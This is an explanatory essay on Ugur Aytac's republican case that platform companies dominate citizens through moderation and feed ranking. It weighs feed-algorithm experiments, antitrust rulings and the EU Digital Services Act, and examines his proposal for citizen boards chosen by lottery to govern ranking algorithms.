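# Ugur Aytac's Republican Case for Democratic Control of Platform and AI Companies

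## How a private company can dominate citizens

Ugur Aytac (Uğur Aytaç in Turkish) is an assistant professor of political philosophy at Utrecht University who works on democratic theory, power and legitimacy. In three papers, he argues that the companies behind the largest social media platforms and search engines hold power over citizens that those citizens do not control, and that democratic publics should control it. "Digital Domination" (2022, printed in *Political Studies* in 2024) diagnoses the problem, while "Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control" (2024) and "What is the Point of Social Media?" (2025) discuss remedies.

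Aytac's diagnosis is based on neo-republicanism, a political theory developed mainly by the philosopher Philip Pettit. Neo-republicans define freedom as the absence of domination, a term they use more strictly than most people do.

### Pettit's account of freedom

On Pettit's definition, one person dominates another if they can interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices. Interfering means restricting someone's options, and Aytac counts making an option more burdensome as a restriction. Power is arbitrary when the people subject to it do not control it, even if it is not used capriciously.

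The stock example of domination is a slave with a kindly master. Hoeksema (2023), in *Digital Domination and the Promise of Radical Republicanism*, uses it to distinguish republican freedom from what Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, the absence of interference. By Berlin's standard the slave is free as long as the master leaves him alone, but republicans consider him unfree even then, because the master could change his mind and the slave would have no say in it. On the republican view, a law that restricts people does not reduce their freedom if they share control over the government that makes it. Anyone who ran a platform would have to delete some posts and order the rest. Aytac objects that the people affected have no control over how the companies do this.

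Pettit distinguishes private domination, which occurs between citizens in families, workplaces and markets, from public domination by the state. The state has a duty to protect people from private domination, and citizens control the state to keep it from dominating them. Elections alone do not give them that control, because elites and majorities can ignore everyone else's interests. Pettit therefore defends contestatory democracy, the view that citizens control government partly through their ongoing ability to challenge its decisions by petition, protest or argument.

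Pettit argues that challenges turn into control over government through what he calls the acceptability game. Where power is dispersed and challengers can expect a hearing, people who want to win a dispute must offer reasons that their opponents could find relevant. As people do this repeatedly and in many places, shared norms about policy emerge, and proposals that break them drop off the agenda. These norms tie government to standards that citizens made without planning to.

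Citizens control the state through exchanges that take place in what political theorists call the public sphere, the formal and informal settings in which people form public opinion. A group that nobody can hear cannot begin such an exchange, so whoever decides who gets heard can influence how citizens control the state.

### Private power with a public target

Pettit calls domination public when the state holds the power and private when a person or firm does. Aytac instead classifies domination by the choices it threatens. In his example, a husband controls his wife's domestic work and social life under patriarchal norms. This is private domination, whatever political causes it may have. If the husband can also curb her political rights, he dominates her as a citizen as well as a wife. Aytac calls a private actor's domination of people in their role as citizens "quasi-public domination."

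The reclassification matters because Pettit considers public domination the more urgent danger. It leads to more private domination, since people cannot rely on a government they don't control to protect them from an employer or a creditor. Aytac applies the same reasoning to firms that can obstruct citizens' challenges to government. Such a firm weakens citizens' control over the state, and with it the state's ability to protect them from everyone else. He also thinks the old classification misleads people about remedies. They treat platform power as another private relationship for the state to regulate, although the state's own procedures depend on public debate that the firm can shape.

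Corporate lobbying also damages democracy, but Aytac uses an analogy to slavery to distinguish it from a company's direct power over citizens. Lobbyists resemble an outsider who influences how a slave is treated by persuading the master. A company that can silence a citizen resembles an outsider who gains the capacity to hurt the slave directly and becomes, in effect, a second master. Aytac considers the second case worse, other things being equal, because people who resist must then fight one more independent power.

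Classifying a company's power as domination of citizens does not by itself show that the problem is urgent. By Aytac's definition, a landlord who can forbid political posters in his tenants' windows also dominates them as citizens, but he does not endanger the republic. In a footnote, Aytac accepts that families and capitalist firms can also interfere with political rights, and says that social media companies differ in how extremely centralised their power is. The urgency therefore comes from scale, and from how much of a country's political argument passes through a few platforms.

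### Content moderation

Companies such as Facebook, Twitter (now X) and YouTube write rules on what users may post, and remove posts or accounts that break them. In 2020 Twitter suspended the account of Lawyers for Civil Rights, a Boston non-profit, after it posted support for the Black Lives Matter movement. Aytac uses the case to show that a company can shut a group out of a political dispute at its own discretion. His argument does not depend on whether Twitter had a good reason. Rules against hate speech are very open to interpretation. Some Black activists complain that Facebook silences their posts against racism, while other critics find it too lenient towards misogyny. The companies' moderators currently settle such cases. Even if all their decisions were right, the power would still be arbitrary, as the kindly master's is. Aytac gives little weight to Facebook's Oversight Board,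 which depends on the goodwill of executives, or to state regulation, which leaves companies much discretion in applying it.

Aytac argues that although people choose to join Twitter and accept its terms, their consent means little because they lose so much by leaving. Movements recruit and coordinate on these platforms, politicians raise money there, and public attention gathers there. It stays because of what economists call a network effect, meaning that a platform is worth more to each user the more people use it. Someone who leaves alone loses the audience, and could avoid that loss only if the audience moved at the same time. Newspapers and television are no substitute, since citizens are mostly listeners there, and a neighbourhood forum reaches only the neighbourhood. Aytac claims only that effective political speech takes more effort elsewhere, not that it is impossible, and he considers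 the extra effort enough to count as a narrowing of options.

Aytac cites a 2018 report that most Americans get their news primarily from social media. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey with lower figures, in which a quarter of US adults call social media their primary news source and half get news there at least sometimes. The lower figures weaken Aytac's argument only to a limited extent, because the argument concerns speaking and organising more than reading.

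Platforms also gave a voice to millions of people whom no editor would have published. Aytac grants this and compares the user to a debtor. A loan gives the borrower more options at first, but if the lender can later use the debt to dictate her choices, he dominates her even though she is better off than before the loan. Likewise, a platform can dominate its users even if they benefited from joining it.

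Critics might add that press barons held such power throughout the twentieth century. Aytac gives two answers. First, press owners' power came from unequal wealth, so public money or pooled resources could fund a rival newspaper, whereas network effects push social media towards monopoly even where money is available. Second, a press owner mainly commands journalists, while a platform company directly regulates what ordinary citizens say. This second difference is one of degree, since an editor who rejects a reader's letter also decides what a citizen may say in that paper, though far fewer citizens depend on letters pages than on platforms.

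A remaining objection is that each interference is trivial, since a banned user can often open a new account and go unnoticed for months. Aytac replies with the idea of micro-domination, borrowed from other republican writers, that many small uncontrolled powers can add up to a serious one. When Facebook took down photographs of breastfeeding under its nudity rule, each removal was an annoyance, but he argues that thousands of them were likely to reinforce old norms about women's bodies and where they may appear. This reply works for rules that affect many people in the same way, but it is weaker for scattered mistakes because their effects have no common direction.

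### Ranking and the cost of deliberation

A company can also control who sees posts without removing any. Feed algorithms choose and order posts for each user, and Aytac claims that this gives companies power over how citizens argue. He describes modes of argument that range from deliberative, where people exchange reasons and sincerely try to engage with the other side, to antagonistic, where they stand on values they will not compromise and cut the discussion short. Some modes mix the two. A sensible citizen might be antagonistic towards racists, to avoid treating racism as a respectable position, but deliberative about euthanasia, where the moral questions are hard. Choosing how to argue is part of exercising political rights, because it affects which way public opinion moves.

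Ranking changes how difficult each mode is. A company that earns money from attention has reason to favour posts that provoke reactions, and Aytac draws on legal scholars who hold that outrage and group loyalty do so most reliably. Patient argument then takes more time and courage. Aytac says an algorithm would dominate citizens just as much if it made it very hard for them to find like-minded people and form a combative group with them, so he is not asking for politeness.

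Aytac argues that a company's design can turn a user's choice at one moment, *t*1, into a restriction at a later one, *t*2. Suppose that someone clicks on a run of angry posts on Monday. The system treats the clicks as a record of her preferences and weights them heavily, so by Friday her feed holds more such posts and fewer of any other kind. She now has to search deliberately to reach a different source. A 2015 study of Facebook found that users' own choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than the ranking did, so it may be that people simply prefer their own side and the software gives them what they want. Aytac considers this picture too static because it leaves out what happens between *t*1 and *t*2.

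It remains unclear what baseline the restriction should be measured against. Every ordering of content makes some things easier to find than others. A chronological feed, for example, favours people who post all day. Aytac compares how hard it is to deliberate under a given algorithm with how hard it was before the algorithm came into use, but that earlier state was not neutral either. His stronger defence is the republican argument that some ordering is unavoidable and the problem is who controls it.

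Aytac acknowledges that studies disagree about echo chambers, closed circles in which people hear only opinions they share. Some studies find them significant, while others find that writers have exaggerated them. If they are exaggerated, he says, his claim about ranking holds only for the users who do end up in them.

### What the field experiments show

Researchers have since published several large experiments on real feeds. Most measure affective polarization, meaning hostility between supporters of rival parties. They often use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

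The early results went against the popular fear that feed algorithms shape political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual feed to a chronological one. According to IDDP's summary, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months and cut the treated group's exposure to like-minded sources from about 54% of content to 36%. This had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures, and the researchers could rule out all but small effects.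 They also found that 20.6% of US users were in echo chambers, getting more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. That figure is a rough estimate of the size of the group to which Aytac would narrow the claim.

Later experiments changed feeds more selectively and did find effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 people in the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. After a week of seeing far fewer of these posts, participants felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group. Another group, which saw more of them for a week, felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates have wide margins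 of error that only just exclude zero.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. It tested five alternative rankings, including some that promoted posts that bridge political divides or added news from reliable outlets. Taken together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other by about 1.5 degrees, roughly as much as the gap had grown over two and a half years of rising polarization. The effect on the researchers' full index was tiny, at 0.027 of a standard deviation, and the study found no change in empathy between the two sides or in support for partisan violence.

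Gauthier's team produced the result most relevant to Aytac's *t*1 and *t*2. They paid X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people finished. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions about policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 of a standard deviation. Switching it off had no comparable effect, and neither switch altered affective polarization. The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and people who switched it off kept following the same accounts. Even on the chronological setting, the feeds of users whom the researchers had moved to the algorithm held 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not been moved. Past exposure had changed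 what users were later offered, much as Aytac supposed. The comparison is limited, as the researchers acknowledge, because people who had already chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that nobody measured.

In August 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) described a study of 715 American X users in *斯坦福大学研究* ("Stanford University research"). The study found that X tended to show people posts that clashed with their values. The posts made them angry, they replied, and the system showed them more of the same. Aytac describes a similar feedback loop, but he emphasised like-minded posts rather than opponents' posts. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that after the findings came out the company changed the algorithm and cut such recommendations by an order of magnitude. Users may well be glad of the change, but they had no more control over it than over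 the original design, so a republican would cite the episode as a small modern example of the kindly master.

Aytac's argument about content moderation does not depend on this research. His claim that ranking is arbitrary power requires only that ranking make some real difference to people's choices. The X experiments indicate that it can, since outsiders with a browser extension shifted political feelings in either direction, and the company has far more control than they had. His empirical claim that feeds built for engagement push citizens into hostile camps and put deliberation out of reach is the most vulnerable to this research. The experiments on Facebook and Instagram do not support it, and those on X found modest effects. However, none of these researchers measured how difficult it becomes to reason with an opponent, which is what Aytac's theory is about. They measured how people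 feel about parties and what they think about policy, which is at best indirect evidence of that difficulty.

Experiments on individuals could also miss part of the effect. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, points out that ranking teaches the people who post what will spread, and so gradually changes what is available to read. A trial that alters a few thousand feeds doesn't change those incentives. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports that a chronological feed consistently reduces the segregation of the debate as a whole, even though Gauthier's team saw no change in individual polarization. Such collective effects would support Aytac's case better than changes in private feeling, since his concern is the public sphere, but the evidence for them is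 still thin.

### Firms or structures

Some republicans agree that platforms threaten freedom but think Aytac defines the threat too narrowly. Radical republicans, many of whom write about work and capitalism, hold that social structures can dominate people just as individual masters can. If a small group owns everything needed for production, a worker can leave any particular employer but must still work for some employer. Hoeksema, who discusses Aytac's paper, applies this idea to platforms. On this view, Google and Facebook are powerful because network effects, patient investors, and control of data and computing infrastructure concentrate power in whichever companies get ahead. Eventually, governments depend on those companies too. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, many European governments built their contact-tracing apps on technology from Google and Apple. Hoeksema adds that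 platforms also influence people more subtly, through habit. People who click "accept" every day come to see the whole arrangement as natural, without any single choice of theirs being blocked.

Aytac limits his account to domination by identifiable agents for two reasons. Radical republicans stress diffuse power, whereas the power of social media companies is centralised and deliberately controlled by corporate bodies. Pettit's framework also includes a developed account of democracy, which Aytac needs for his argument about contestation and prefers not to complicate. The focus on identifiable agents seems right for moderation and ranking, since somebody at Twitter could suspend an account and somebody at X could reduce the number of infuriating posts that users see.

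Aytac's explanation of why users cannot leave relies on network effects, which no executive decides. A new owner of a dominant platform would inherit the same hold over its users. In *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* (2025), Hoeksema accepts that particular firms dominate but argues that republicans should give priority to the structures behind them. His disagreement with Aytac is mostly about where to intervene. If the structure produces the power, then rights to consent, or to take one's account elsewhere, will not remove it.

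## Why markets, antitrust, self-governance and regulation fall short

Aytac's first paper depends on Pettit's definition of freedom, which many democrats do not share. *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* argues from a broader standard, that no political, social or economic elite should control how the public sphere functions. Aytac defines this functioning as the ways public opinion forms, including debate, protest and the setting of the political agenda. An elite controls these if it can skew them heavily towards its own interests, for instance by keeping an issue out of public view or denying a group the means to take part.

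Aytac calls the standard thin because three rival schools of democratic theory can accept it. Deliberative democrats, who care most about the quality of public reasoning, want opinion to form free of elite pressure. Republicans need a public sphere in which citizens can resist the powerful. Realists value democracy mainly because it stops elites from entrenching themselves. A reader who rejects Pettit can therefore still follow the 2024 argument. But the standard only identifies who must not control the public sphere, so people who accept it may still disagree about who should.

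### How corporate algorithms fail the standard

Companies have algorithmic power, meaning they can use automated systems to decide who sees what and on what terms. Aytac argues that this power fails the standard in three ways.

First, the companies decide what political equality means online. Suppose a ranking system promotes emotional posts, and one political camp writes more of them. The result may be fair if equality means applying the same justifiable rule to everyone, but not if it means giving each side similar visibility. Giving users more of what they already like doesn't avoid the problem, because a minority then has little chance to reach the majority and change its mind. Aytac cites research in which Twitter's personalisation helped right-wing parties at least as much as left-wing ones, and experiments in which YouTube's recommendations moderated partisan bias. His case doesn't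 depend on either finding, because he objects to a few companies making the choice at all.

The second failure concerns the press. Facebook and Google supplied about 70% of news sites' external traffic in 2017, and when Facebook began to favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers in 2016, news outlets lost much of their visibility. Editors who depend on advertising therefore choose and frame stories partly by guessing what the algorithm will spread. Aytac thinks this differs from the pressure newspapers have always faced to attract readers, because that pressure came from millions of scattered people, whereas a few companies can now set the terms of success. He grants that journalists say their own principles still matter.

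Third, citizens lose a chance to correct older imbalances of power. Elites hold power partly by keeping awkward subjects off the agenda. Ranking systems are very good at directing attention, so citizens who controlled them could make neglected subjects more prominent. This complaint is about a missed benefit, and a remedy for it must do more than a remedy for the other two. Dispersing the companies' power isn't enough, because someone has to direct attention to those subjects.

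### A market in algorithms

Some platforms have planned a kind of app store where users would choose among competing ranking algorithms. In 2022, Aytac had some sympathy for this idea. He thought content moderation needed collective control, because people disagree about which common rules they want, but that individual choice might reduce domination through ranking. The choices available then, typically newest first or most popular first, were too limited to do this because the company still set the options. A genuine marketplace could shift power away from the company.

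Aytac objects that such a market would fragment the public. Citizens need some common awareness of public affairs to notice a threat to their freedom and organise against it, and they may lose that awareness if they each tailor their own feed. In the 2024 paper, he adds that decentralised networks, where each community sets its own norms, can favour small groups over a wider public.

The obvious reply is that personalised feeds already show every user something different, so a market would break up a forum that users don't share much to begin with. In 2022 Aytac thought a market would probably increase fragmentation, but in 2024 he wrote more cautiously that it "might exacerbate" complaints about fragmentation. Neither paper offers evidence that people who choose their own algorithm would have less in common than people whose algorithm a company has tuned for engagement. The Prosocial Ranking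 Challenge showed that several rankings can run on one network.

Aytac has a better argument for doubting that people would choose a ranking that bridges political divides, though he makes it later in the 2024 paper and for a different purpose. A smoker may want a cigarette and still vote for a smoking ban. Similarly, someone may enjoy a feed that she would not, as a citizen, want everybody to have. A market in algorithms would respond only to her preference as a user.

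### Breaking up the companies

Antitrust law, which governs monopolies and mergers, is a more familiar way to disperse power. A government could split the largest companies or stop them from buying young rivals. Aytac objects, first, that splitting a large network damages the forum, because people value it for letting them reach many others, and second, that the smaller companies would still control their own algorithms. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute supports the second objection, noting that a break-up would not directly change the companies' rules of access or their control over speech.

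The legal scholar Jack Balkin defends antitrust by arguing that fragmentation can be healthy. Many platforms with different speech rules would give a country many kinds of conversation and make any single company's rules matter less. In *What is the Point of Social Media?*, Aytac (2025) agrees that varied communities are valuable but replies that they also need shared infrastructure where they can meet and form a wider public.

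That reply assumes that smaller companies mean smaller networks. This would be less true if interoperability rules required platforms to exchange posts, as email providers exchange messages. People on different services might still pay attention to different things, but so might people on a single large platform. Aytac's second objection is also less decisive than it looks. If twenty companies each ran a modest network, no one group would control the public sphere, which is all his standard requires. He needs the third failure, the lost chance to direct attention, to explain why dispersing control is not enough. Someone who thinks nobody should deliberately steer public attention could accept his standard and still consider antitrust sufficient.

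Competition law might also come to address democratic harm directly. Gerbrandy, Morozovaite and Phoa (2025) propose three ways for EU competition law to recognise harm to public discourse, the boldest being an independent theory of harm to democracy. Their proposal would partly answer the complaint that antitrust ignores speech, but a competition authority would then have to judge what healthy public discourse is.

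### Is Meta a monopoly?

In 2022 Aytac wrote that the largest companies' near-monopoly left users with no realistic way to leave. A US court has since considered a version of this claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, Judge James Boasberg ruled on 18 November 2025 that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta currently holds a monopoly, whatever power it may have had when it bought the two companies.

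The case depended on which apps compete with one another. The FTC counted only apps for keeping up with friends, which were Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the very small MeWe. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that TikTok and YouTube belong in the same market, which leaves Meta with about 30% of the time people spend there. The FTC's own expert estimated that Meta's share would be 54% if YouTube were excluded. That is still less than American courts normally require to find monopoly power, and it is down from an estimated 58% in 2022.

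The ruling is awkward for Aytac, but the judge asked whether one company could exploit consumers without losing them to rivals, whereas Aytac asks whether citizens control the companies that govern their speech. He also considers the biggest companies together. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, he accepts that a single platform probably could not silence anyone completely, but argues that each still matters because there are so few. In his sense of the word, then, three or four large companies can dominate citizens even while competing fiercely for their time.

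Still, competition makes leaving easier. The court found that people often use all five of the main apps, so an activist whom Facebook bans can look for an audience on TikTok or YouTube. She would still lose her existing audience, but her position is better than the phrase "near-monopoly" suggests. In the 2025 paper, Aytac concedes that market leaders change over the decades but argues that a temporary monopoly can still control public opinion while it lasts. On the court's findings, Meta was not even a temporary monopoly in 2025. His argument would be safer if he based it on market concentration rather than monopoly.

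The evidence about how people use the apps is at least as relevant to Aytac's argument as the verdict. Americans now spend only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' content. Most of the rest goes to short videos by strangers, which an AI system selects. This weakens the network effect Aytac relies on, since an app that mainly shows strangers' videos can be useful even if your friends aren't on it. It also makes the ranking system more powerful, because people increasingly see posts the system picked instead of posts by authors they chose to follow.

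MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported in October that the FTC was asking an appeals court to reinstate its antitrust case against Meta. On search, which the 2024 paper also covers, Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* notes that two federal judges have found that Google illegally monopolised online search and advertising markets. The search case is also on appeal, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides had asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. For now, the monopoly premise has more legal support for search engines than for social media.

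### Letting companies govern themselves

Companies could instead limit their own power. They already let users flag posts, and some publish information about their moderation. Facebook went furthest by creating the Oversight Board, an outside panel that can uphold or reverse its content decisions. Aytac thinks such measures fall short because Pettit requires citizens' access to channels of influence to be unconditional, and executives can remove these channels whenever they want.

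In January 2025, Meta's leaders decided to end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hate speech. The Oversight Board could still overturn rulings on particular posts, but it could not veto changes to the rules. Some users thought the old rules were too strict and welcomed the change, while others feared more abuse. Neither group had any control over the decision, so the episode fits Aytac's objection whichever group was right.

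A defender of self-governance could say that the board was just too weak. A company might give an outside body authority over general rules as well as single cases, fund it permanently, and write a charter that executives could not amend. That would address the worry about goodwill but leave open who appoints the members. If the company does, an economic elite has chosen the people who are supposed to check it. A new owner can also undo a great deal. In *The democratic purpose of social media*, Patberg observes that when Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many people reacted as though they had lost a shared civic space, although it had always been private property.

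### Regulation

Democratic states already regulate platforms on matters such as data protection, copyright and incitement to crime. This invites the objection that if citizens control the state and the state controls the companies, there may be no domination. Aytac responds to this objection in each of his three papers, but his response has changed.

In 2022, Aytac argued that regulation is too weak. Laws use broad terms such as "hate speech", and the companies decide what these mean in practice. He compares this to labour law, which still leaves managers considerable power because they interpret and apply the rules. More precise laws create a different problem, because a company that faces fines for leaving illegal posts up but none for deleting lawful ones will delete too much. Legislators are also slow, because they must bargain with one another while the technology changes.

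By 2024 Aytac was worried that regulation could be too strong. If governments went beyond setting limits and took charge of ranking, politicians would influence how visible their own critics are, which he likens to letting a defendant pick the jury. Politicians want to be re-elected, and wealthy interests lobby them. The public sphere exists partly to restrain politicians, and it can't do that if they run it.

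The two complaints are compatible, even though they seem opposed. The first concerns laws that tell companies what not to do, and the second concerns governments deciding what people see. But some regulation fits neither description. A law could require companies to assess risks, open their data to researchers and hear appeals, without letting a minister choose which posts to promote. An agency whose heads serve fixed terms is also less exposed to electoral pressure than a legislature, although politicians usually appoint those heads. Aytac's jury comparison is a stronger argument against direct political control than against these arrangements.

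In 2025 Aytac returned to the weakness of regulation and gave more weight to regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. He thinks capture is especially likely if states treat platforms as public utilities. Supporters of that approach want dominant platforms to have duties like those of a telephone company, such as carrying everyone's messages without discrimination, and to face closer public oversight. Aytac replies that this oversight gives well-organised companies a reason to lobby the regulator. He acknowledges that his own reform of companies' internal structure would need legislation and so is also exposed to capture. He claims only that it would hold up better once public attention had moved on.

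Despite these criticisms, Aytac called regulation an important tool in 2022, and in 2025 he proposed a division of labour in which the law sets limits and makes companies liable for breaking them, while reform from within governs what they do inside those limits. He also accepts that antitrust can disperse power effectively. Patberg, who also wants social media to help citizens challenge political elites, trusts the state more. He thinks the most promising path is public regulation that protects the platform features that empower civil society and helps alternatives grow from below.

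### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is a good test of these arguments. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Recent enforcement supports part of Aytac's case. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, which had been seen billions of times in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta had identified the risk, but the Commission says the risk remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual risk reports. The law lets a company assess its own risks and choose its own countermeasures, which is the discretion Aytac describes. Enforcement is also slow. The Commission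 opened its proceedings in April 2024, and more than two and a half years later its findings on scams are still provisional, and Meta may reply before any fine.

Other cases suggest that Aytac underrates what regulation can do. In the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, dated 30 November 2026, Meta promises easier ways to report illegal posts and contest moderation decisions. The Commission made these promises legally binding and gave Meta four months to carry them out. This should matter to a republican because users gain a right to challenge decisions, and no executive can withdraw that right at will. Meta still hears the complaints itself, and users still don't write the rules, but the objection that the Oversight Board depends on Meta's goodwill does not apply to these commitments.

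The act also covers how platforms rank content. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported in July that the Commission had found Facebook and Instagram in violation over addictive design, including endless scrolling and personalised recommendation algorithms. This is closer to the kind of state involvement that Aytac feared in 2024. The danger he describes would arise if officials used similar powers to decide which political views deserve an audience. So far, the Commission has used them in these three cases only to address compulsive use, fraud and complaints procedures.

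### The dilemma

Aytac thinks these remedies leave a dilemma. A democracy needs large forums where different parts of the public can meet, but whoever runs such a forum gains great power over it. Dispersing that power through markets or break-ups risks destroying the forum. He traces the problem to platforms being built environments. Market prices can emerge without anyone planning them, but someone has to design how a feed is ordered.

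Aytac's solution is to keep a body with the authority to design the forum but prevent any identifiable elite from occupying it. He draws on the French philosopher Claude Lefort, who described power in a democracy as an "empty place" that nobody owns and people fill only temporarily. Companies and career politicians both fail this test. Aytac also rules out tyranny by a majority, so a simple popular vote on algorithms would be unacceptable too.

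The dilemma is serious only if a shared public needs a single designer, and history suggests that it may not. Balkin's *How to Regulate and Not Regulate Social Media*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how twentieth-century newspapers and broadcasters curated public discourse, each under its own editorial standards. Together they sustained a public conversation that no single company designed. But it was a narrow conversation, since media companies often restricted speech far more than the law required, and most citizens could only listen. Interoperable platforms might combine that variety of editorial standards with far wider participation, but they could not decide together to bring a neglected subject to everyone's attention. Aytac and the defenders of antitrust fundamentally disagree about how much a democracy loses without that ability, and his case for a common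 authority over algorithms depends on the answer.

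## Citizen boards and a democratic corporate purpose

Aytac wants to give this common authority to ordinary people picked by lottery. A Citizen Board of Governance would sit inside each dominant platform company, with binding power over its ranking and recommendation algorithms. The board is a kind of mini-public, a group of citizens selected at random to learn about an issue, deliberate, and advise or decide. Ireland has used mini-publics on same-sex marriage and abortion. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made them a permanent part of city government.

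### Who would sit on the board

In a 2024 paper, Aytac counts five companies large enough to need a board. Each board would have 51 members and operate within one country, under a national law. Organisers would choose members by stratified random sampling, dividing the population into groups, such as by age or region, and drawing names at random from each. Members would serve for three years, with a third replaced every year. Service would be voluntary, but the pay would be good enough that people without savings could accept. The boards would deal only with algorithms, because lay people would have time to master one subject but not several.

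Aytac prefers a lottery to elections because money and organisation win elections but can't easily influence a random draw. Members also can't stand for re-election, so they have less reason to develop interests of their own. But a lottery wouldn't stop a company from trying to win over members during their three-year terms, perhaps with the prospect of a job afterwards. The proposal's anti-corruption rules cover the contracts a board awards, but not its members' later careers.

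Ten experts in fields such as software engineering, law and ethics would support each board. They would supervise the lottery, train the members and answer their questions. Each of the country's ten largest parties would appoint one expert, so that no party could dominate. This rule suits a country with many parties better than the United States, where eight of the ten appointments would go to parties with very few voters. It also lets politicians choose the people who supervise the lottery, although Aytac's main objection to state control was that politicians shouldn't choose the people who judge them.

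### From complaint to decision

To see how a board would work, suppose a platform changes how it ranks posts, and a federation of tenants' groups finds that its posts now reach a fifth of their former audience. The company explains that its new model demotes posts with links to petitions because users tend to scroll past them.

The federation must first get the issue onto the board's agenda. When a board sets its agenda for a term, it must hold an adversarial proceeding, a structured debate in which rival experts and groups contest each other's claims in front of the citizen members. The board invites some participants on its experts' advice, but any movement that collects enough signatures can send a representative. The board must relate its agenda to the problems raised in the proceeding, though it needn't pursue every complaint. It can also open a proceeding at any other time.

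At the proceeding, the company's engineers say the change is purely technical because the new model predicts more accurately what people will read. A university researcher replies that the model was trained on data from a period when the platform showed petition links in small type, so the company had caused some of the lack of interest. The members can't check the code, but they can see whether the engineers have an answer. Aytac takes this method from the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk and expects it to expose value judgements that experts present as technical facts.

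If the tenants persuade the board, it can freeze the new ranking. It could have vetoed the change before launch if it had known about it. The board can also commission a replacement. Its members would describe the effects they want, such as petition links losing no more reach than other links, and choose a team from a university, a research institute or the company to build it. The directors would have to cooperate, and the company and the public would share the cost.

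The board must justify its decision at a public hearing by explaining why the ranking has more than a negligible effect on democratic communication. The company can dispute that claim in an administrative court. A constitutional court would hear claims that the decision discriminates against a protected group or unacceptably restricts free speech. Neither court may consider whether the decision is good for democracy. If the challenges fail, the company has to comply.

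Unlike Facebook's Oversight Board, a citizen board could overturn a change to the rules. But Aytac leaves each board's voting procedure open and sets no deadlines, so a ruling could come after parliament has voted on the rent bill, when it would be of little use to tenants.

### How representative are 51 people?

Aytac concedes that 51 members is "far from ideal" for representing a population, but he thinks a larger board would struggle to coordinate. He doesn't quantify the problem, so the figures below come from a separate calculation that assumes simple random sampling.

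| | One board (51 people) | Five boards together (255 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error, at 95% confidence | about 14 percentage points | about 6 percentage points |
| Chance that a 5% minority has no seat | about 7% | about 2 in a million |

On a board of 51 members drawn at random, the margin of error for a view that half the population holds is 1.96 × √(0.25/51), or about 14 percentage points. A 5% minority has about a 7% chance (0.95⁵¹) of getting no seat. A view that 45% of the public holds would have a majority on the board in nearly one draw in four.

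Stratification reduces these risks for the groups it covers. A 5% minority will get two or three seats if organisers reserve places for it. *Community by Design* (2025) suggests going further and giving small groups more than their share of places in such discussions. Both methods require someone to decide in advance which groups matter, and few organisers would think to reserve seats for people who sign tenants' petitions.

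Aytac adds, correctly, that the five boards taken together form a better sample, but each board decides alone. Facebook's 51 board members would make the decisions for Facebook's users, and there is about a 32% chance that at least one of the five boards has no member from a given 5% minority. Pooling would help if the boards voted jointly on common rules. With separate votes, their errors might at most partly cancel out across the public sphere as a whole.

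However, a board does more than record its members' opinions. A minority without a seat could still argue its case at a proceeding, although it could not vote.

### Experts and legitimacy

Aytac argues that members can judge results without understanding code, in response to the possible objection that the experts would really be in charge. For instance, members could check whether a moderation system wrongly removes posts from different groups at the same rate. Replacing a third of the members each year also lets newcomers learn from colleagues and not only from experts. He adds that some algorithms are too opaque for anyone to explain fully, but that company directors and regulators face the same problem.

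Checking results works once the members know what to measure. But reasonable measures of fairness can conflict, so an expert who chooses the measure may settle the question before the members see any results. Adversarial proceedings are a good safeguard only if someone notices that choice. *From Clicks to Consensus* reviews encouraging research, which finds that mini-publics deliberate well and that elites can't easily manipulate them through framing. But mini-publics usually meet for a limited period, so this evidence applies less to people who work alongside the same specialists for three years.

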